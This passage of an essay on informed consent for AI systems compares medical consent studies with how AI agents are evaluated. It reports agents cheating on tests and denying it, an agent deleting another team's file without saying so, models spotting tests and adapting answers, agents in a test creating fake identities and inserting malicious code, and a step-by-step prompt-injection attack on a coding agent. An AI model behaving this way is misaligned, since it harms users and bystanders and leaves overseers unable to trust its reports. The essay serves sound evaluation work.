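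Physicians Practice (2026) offers a sample script for asking patients to consent. The doctor tells the patient that a secure AI assistant will help take notes, that this lets the doctor listen more, and that the doctor can turn it off. These are the right points to start with, especially the last. But the script leaves out who makes the software and where the recording goes, so those details have to come from the form that follows. The doctor also promises that "The AI only records medical details we discuss". That promise is doubtful, because the software listens to the whole visit, and some clinicians in the study felt more accountable because it recorded every interaction.

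Patients may hear even less about AI that makes a diagnosis. Clinics in Tanzania use a program called CAD4TB to check chest X-rays for tuberculosis when no radiologist is available. In an early test, the program gave a person with tuberculosis a higher score than a person without it about 84% of the time. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* finds that patients aren't told that software read their X-ray, how often it is wrong, or how to ask a person to check the result. Someone whose tuberculosis the program misses may go home untreated and infect her family.

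A clinic without a radiologist can't offer patients much choice, because refusing the program might mean that no one reads their X-ray. But the clinic can explain in one sentence that the test misses some cases and that anyone who keeps coughing should come back. The paper found no systematic research on what patients in the region understand about such systems, so nobody can yet compare their understanding with that of trial participants.

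A good explanation of an AI system doesn't make up for the system being bad. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) argues that a hospital must first have good evidence that a system is safe, effective and fair, and only then ask which uses patients should decide on. A patient can reasonably decide whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before her first appointment, or whether her doctor uses note-taking software, which the doctor can switch off for her without affecting the next patient. But it makes little sense to ask her whether the hospital's records system should warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, because the warning is built into how the hospital works.

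### The surgical consent experiment

AI might also do the explaining. Busy surgeons often leave the consent conversation to a junior doctor, sometimes on the morning of the operation. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (Allen, Rodríguez Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) tested how the British public would feel if a chatbot took over much of that work.

In one study, 376 people read the same transcript, written by GPT-4, of a conversation with Robin, a patient about to have a gallbladder removed. The conversation covered the risks, benefits and alternatives. One group thought Robin was talking to the surgeon, another to a junior doctor, and the third to an AI app called Consent-GPT. Participants then imagined being Robin and rated the process.

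| Who Robin appeared to talk to | Satisfied with the process | Thought the consent was valid |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| A junior doctor | 93.1% | 96.2% |
| Consent-GPT | 59.5% | 87.6% |

The app and the human conversations gave the same information, but the conversations lasted ten minutes, in person, on the day of the operation, while Robin could use the app at any time in the two weeks before. The extra time to think or change one's mind ought to have favoured the app. People might also have judged the app less favourably if they missed having a doctor in the room. One participant thought that Robin might have picked up on a live doctor's body language and asked more questions.

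At least 28% of the Consent-GPT group thought Robin's consent was valid but weren't satisfied with how the app obtained it. These views are consistent, since someone can dislike having a machine explain an operation and still accept that Robin knew what would happen and agreed to it.

The reverse, in which people are satisfied with a process that has failed to inform them, is more dangerous. In the HIV trial, 98.9% of participants were satisfied with how they had learned about the study, yet 18.8% didn't know that chance would decide their treatment. So at least one person in six was satisfied but unaware of this. Satisfaction is weak evidence of understanding because people can't tell that a fact is missing if they have never heard of it.

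The surgical experiment shows this too. Participants also imagined that Robin had suffered a complication. Their median rating for whether Robin would be justified in suing was 10 out of 100 if the surgeon had mentioned the risk beforehand, and 75 if not. For the app, the medians were 20 and 81. People evidently care a great deal about what a patient hears, but participants judged the omission only after the experimenters had pointed it out. On the morning of the operation, Robin would have had no reason to complain because he or she wouldn't have known that anything had been left out.

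Asking patients about satisfaction still has some value. A patient who felt rushed or afraid to ask questions may not have decided freely, and her answer could reveal this when a quiz wouldn't. But the experiment didn't measure what participants learned from the transcript, beyond a basic check that they had followed the story, so it can't show whether an app would leave real patients better or worse informed than a surgeon. Similarly, if a company reported 97% satisfaction with its set-up screens, that would be very little evidence that its customers' consent was valid.

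### Which facts about an AI system people can learn

Ana could probably learn what her agent does, who receives her data and how to turn it off. These facts resemble the ones that about three quarters of trial participants grasp, and they don't require her to change how she thinks about software. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (Huijts and Suilen, 2025) describes a Dutch university's AI platform that presents such facts when people need them. Students choosing a model see which country processes their data and roughly what the model costs, and they must acknowledge this information the first time they pick a model hosted only in the United States. The six-month pilot had 300 users but didn't test what they remembered, and clicking to acknowledge the information doesn't show that a student understood it.

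The size of a risk is harder to convey, though the right format helps. In one large simulation that Nishimura and colleagues reviewed, parents who saw the risks and benefits of a trial as pictures scored 67% on average, compared with 49% for parents who read them as text. Tables did no better than text. For Ana, a dollar figure for the most she could lose would be even simpler.

The danger of forged emails is even harder to explain, because it conflicts with how she probably pictures the agent. If she thinks of it as a human assistant, she will expect it to notice when a stranger's email starts giving it orders. A warning that "malicious content may affect performance" would not change that picture, much as the cancer patient fitted the word "random" into an existing belief. She first needs to learn that the agent can mistake text in an email for an instruction from her. The company could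 show her by letting a forged invoice take over a practice account with pretend money, then ask her to explain what happened. This suggestion extrapolates from the medical trials, none of which involved an AI agent.

Spending twelve minutes on a lesson like this is reasonable before someone connects an inbox and a payment card, but not every time an app requires her date of birth. A chatbot could do some of the teaching at low cost. In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) propose that patients talk to a doctor first and then question a language model at home for as long as they like. The model would report anything they seemed not to understand, and the doctor would go over it with them before accepting their consent. A small 2009 trial provides limited early evidence for the idea. A computerised character explained a consent form about as well as a person did,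 and among people with adequate health literacy, both did better than the form alone.

But Ana has no doctor to check the result, and a chatbot supplied by the company would be explaining the company's own product. The company might not want the chatbot to explain too well if a fuller account puts off as many customers as it did patients in the note-taking study.

No explanation could let Ana follow how the model arrives at a particular payment. Nor could one tell her how next year's version will behave, or how often attacks will succeed if nobody has measured the rate. She can still learn that these things are unknown.

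The company could therefore ask her, before it connects her card, what might happen if someone sent her agent a fake bill. If she still couldn't answer after seeing the demonstration, the company could offer her a version that pays only the companies she has listed.

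## Whether anyone can evaluate the system

A demonstration with pretend money could show Ana that a forged email can take over her agent, but not how often this happens. Someone else would have to measure that, and several of the positions on consent assume that someone can. Ana's sister is a good proxy only if she can find out how big the risk is. A regulator can't forbid unreasonable risks without estimating them. Steinberg's institutions, which are supposed to make up for what users don't know, couldn't protect users if their experts were guessing too.

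A contract settles who bears a loss, however likely the loss is, and Ana's bank limit works even if nobody can evaluate the agent. But the limit doesn't cover her clients' manuscripts, so it matters a great deal whether anyone knows how great the risk to them is.

Developers often don't fully know what their own systems can do or how they will behave. In August 2026, after running its own tests, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that an upcoming model called Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

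### Knowing how often something fails

Drug companies can't guarantee how their products will behave either, and sometimes they can't explain how they work. Psychiatrists have treated bipolar disorder with lithium since John Cade reported its effect on mania in 1949. Scientists still disagree about how it works, but randomised trials have shown that it prevents relapses. Doctors also know roughly how much is poisonous, so they check the level in their patients' blood. A patient can give informed consent to lithium without knowing how it works, because she can learn how often it helps and harms patients.

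An evaluator can study an AI agent in the same way, by sending it 1,000 forged invoices and counting how many it pays. This is easier than a drug trial in some respects, because the evaluator can run the agent thousands of times a day with pretend money, and copies of a model are identical, unlike patients.

AI agents differ from drugs in other respects. A lithium tablet bought next year will contain the same substance, but an AI company can replace a model overnight. Attackers look for emails that no tester thought of, and nobody does anything like that to a drug. Side effects usually affect patients independently, whereas an email that fools one copy of an agent may well fool most of the others that week. A tablet also works the same way whether or not it is part of a trial, while a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

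### What published failure rates tell a user

In December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models perform on the firm's tests. One test measures how often agents cheat, for instance by tampering with whatever scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which someone asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

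Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios, repeated the runs, and averaged the results. The rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. If each of Ana's tasks carried the same independent chance of cheating, her chance of at least one cheat in 30 tasks would be

1 − (1 − rate)³⁰

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | At least one cheat in 30 tasks, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 21% |
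| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 72% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 92% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Almost certain |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Almost certain |

Ana shouldn't take the last column literally. A test of cheating has to give the agent some way to cheat, and most electricity bills don't. The average also hides where the failures are. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score

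20% ÷ 25 = 0.8%

and a user whose work resembled that one scenario would face a risk of 20%. Small differences between models may be noise too. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

She can infer that her choice of model matters, because the gap between cheating rates of 4.1% and 62.8% is too large to be measurement error. But she worries more about attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. On Gray Swan's test of such attacks, Google's newest models were among the most resistant, although they cheat more than OpenAI's. If she chose an agent by its cheating score, she could end up with one that is easier to fool with a forged invoice.

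Tests can also keep a model off the market. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown what the company saw as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. This is better evidence than a good score, because the company gave up a planned launch over the result. But Ana can't learn from it how much deception OpenAI would have tolerated, and the company was judging its own product.

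### Why evaluators get different numbers

Evaluators can disagree widely even about how often agents cheat. Earlier audits of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, found cheating in 37.1% of passes. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the testing system's files. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the audits covered different models and didn't all count the same thing, but a user who had seen only the lowest would have badly underestimated how often agents cheat.

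Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), an OpenAI model was told that a chess game would test "your ability", and it secretly used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang defined ability as the model's own thinking, it used the program in none of five attempts. Some apparent cheating may therefore be a misreading of vague instructions. Ana's instruction to keep on top of her bills was also vague, so a system could misread it too.

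Telling the agent not to cheat would help her somewhat. In Kouremetis' study, the strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although for four models an instruction made cheating more common. Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated is less promising. When the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

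Better-designed tests can detect some cheating without relying on human or AI judges, who can miss things. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in its tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This method only catches cheating that uses the planted loopholes.

### What tests miss

Failures that an attacker invents later are the hardest to count. Heaton (2026) gives an example in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*. Anthropic paid an outside firm to attack its programming agent, Claude Code, in a mode that lets it act without asking the user each time. The firm hid instructions in material the agent would read. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded.

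Statisticians have a rule of thumb for results like this. After n independent trials without a failure, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. For 720 trials that is about 0.4%. But ten repeats of one scenario aren't really independent, and counting only the scenarios gives

3 ÷ 72 ≈ 4.2%

Then Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, attacked the same agent and succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. He built a web page that looked like an archive of notebooks and asked the agent to summarise it. His server refused the agent's normal request, so the agent tried another tool, which downloaded a compressed folder. The agent refused to run the program inside and wrote its own small script. But it ran the script in Rehberger's folder, where he had put a file with the same name as a standard component, and the script loaded his file instead.

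Both results can be right, because the firm measured how the agent handled the attacks in its 72 scenarios, while Rehberger tested one attack that he had designed to get through. Neither result measures Ana's risk, which depends on how many criminals go to that much trouble to get a translator's payment card.

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested. Such a model may give evaluators the answers they expect. Car regulators faced a cruder version of this problem in 2015, when Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Regulators could respond by measuring exhaust on the road. Similarly, AI evaluators could make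 tests more realistic or study what agents do for real users.

But realistic tests can hurt people. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts to create fake identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. By October it could resume most of its work, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The people affected hadn't agreed to take part, so testing whether a system is safe can itself raise the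 problem of third-party consent.

An agent that behaves well alone may behave badly among other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and the share that cheated reached 94% if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If Ana's agent works alongside a supplier's, a cheating rate measured when hers works alone could be far too low.

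Scores also go out of date when a model is updated. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. A newer model can also be worse than its developer will accept, as GPT-6.1 Astra was. Once a system is in use, monitors can catch some of what the tests missed, but the AI Security Institute finds that several of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening.

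Most testing can't measure the risk of rare disasters. By the same rule of thumb, showing that an agent leaks a confidential document less than once in 100,000 tasks would take 300,000 realistic runs without a leak. If a million people each gave it ten tasks a month, even that rate would mean 100 leaks a month. Nobody could safely measure how often a superintelligence would escape human control by letting it escape a few times.

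Drug trials miss rare harms too. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, after a longer trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Regulators therefore collect reports of side effects after approving a drug, and people have begun to collect similar reports about AI. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the testing organisation METR, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 unverified reports from users, of which an AI classifier rated 121 as severe. Neither source includes the number of tasks that went well, so they can reveal a new kind of failure but not how common it is.

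### Judging medical AI by its risk

Hospitals have to decide whether to use opaque AI systems. Language models may be unable to meet some ethicists' requirement that doctors use only AI whose workings people can follow. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* (Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2026) proposes judging a system by its "implementation risk" instead, meaning what could go wrong when a particular hospital uses it for a particular job.

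The hospital first asks whether there is a reasonable scientific case for using the system at all. It then looks for ways the system could fail in practice, such as old equipment or patients unlike those in the training data. Finally it weighs the harms and benefits, using the formula

risk = probability of harm × severity × uncertainty

where uncertainty is 1 divided by the evaluator's confidence. Suppose Ana's expected loss from forged invoices is $3 a month, but the evaluator is only 25% confident in that figure. The uncertainty is 4, so the formula counts the risk as $12. This is a sensible way to make ignorance expensive. But Allen and colleagues use the same three factors for benefits, which, read literally, would make a doubtful benefit look bigger. A cautious hospital should multiply benefits by its confidence instead.

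The result puts the system into one of three classes. A minimal-risk system can go into standard use with routine checks on its output. A moderate-risk system counts as innovative and needs closer supervision. A high-risk system counts as experimental, and the hospital needs research ethics approval and rigorous clinical evidence. The hospital waits until then to consider cost and whether patients must consent.

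Allen and colleagues apply this to Consent-GPT, an imagined app that explains operations to patients. They find a good theoretical case for it, partly because a randomised trial found that language models could give clinical information about as well as doctors, but how it would work in a real hospital is much less certain. They also note that doctors' own explanations aren't always accurate or unbiased. Ana, too, might pay a convincing forged invoice. An agent that pays one in 500 could do better than her, though it might receive invoices that criminals wrote specially for agents.

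A hospital can use the method to act on an estimate, but must get the estimate elsewhere. Allen and colleagues allow the probabilities to come from trials, past data or expert opinion, and for a new agent, only expert opinion may be available. Regulators have more experience with narrower tools. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved 692 medical devices that use AI by October 2023, but none that relied purely on generative AI. For systems that keep changing, Britain's medicines regulator has published principles on "predetermined change control", under which a developer sets out in advance what it may alter and how it will test the result.

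By this standard, an agent that pays five listed companies under a bank limit might qualify for standard use, but one that reads a whole inbox looks experimental. A hospital that wanted to try the inbox agent would have to treat the agent's users much more like research volunteers than customers.

### Which evaluator Ana could rely on

Ana needs a test of the whole product she is buying, including its access to email and payments, because a score for the underlying model doesn't cover that access. The testers should be people like Rehberger, who change their approach when an attack fails, and they should publish how many of them tried and for how long. They should repeat the test before the company changes the model.

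She also needs a record of what happens to real customers. The company could publish the number of mistaken payments and leaked messages per 100,000 tasks, and an outside auditor could check the figures against refunds and complaints. This record would cover attacks that no tester imagined, and a model that behaves differently when it detects a test couldn't distort it. The first customers wouldn't have this record, so they should start with low limits and little access.

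An evaluator whose income depends on the verdict shouldn't publish it. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and publishes every result, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It sensibly keeps its test questions secret so that they don't end up in training data, but this stops outsiders from checking them. A second evaluator with access to the questions could do so. The AI Security Institute doesn't sell its verdicts, and it can study dangerous abilities that a private firm shouldn't test alone, although it needs companies to give it early access. It has also reported an accident of its own, which counts in its favour. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, encourages evaluators to check their test records for cheating and share what they find.

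Even if Ana doesn't understand an evaluator's methods, she can check who pays it, whether it has ever published a bad result about a paying client, and whether it tested the version she is using. After a year or two, she could also check whether the products it rated safest had fewer incidents.

With good figures, she could settle at least one of her decisions. Without a bank limit, the agent was worth using only if her monthly chance of losing $8,000 was below 1%, and she didn't know whether it was. If an audited record showed a chance of 0.1%, she could reasonably go ahead, provided she could afford the loss. At 2%, she should keep the limit or pay the bills herself.
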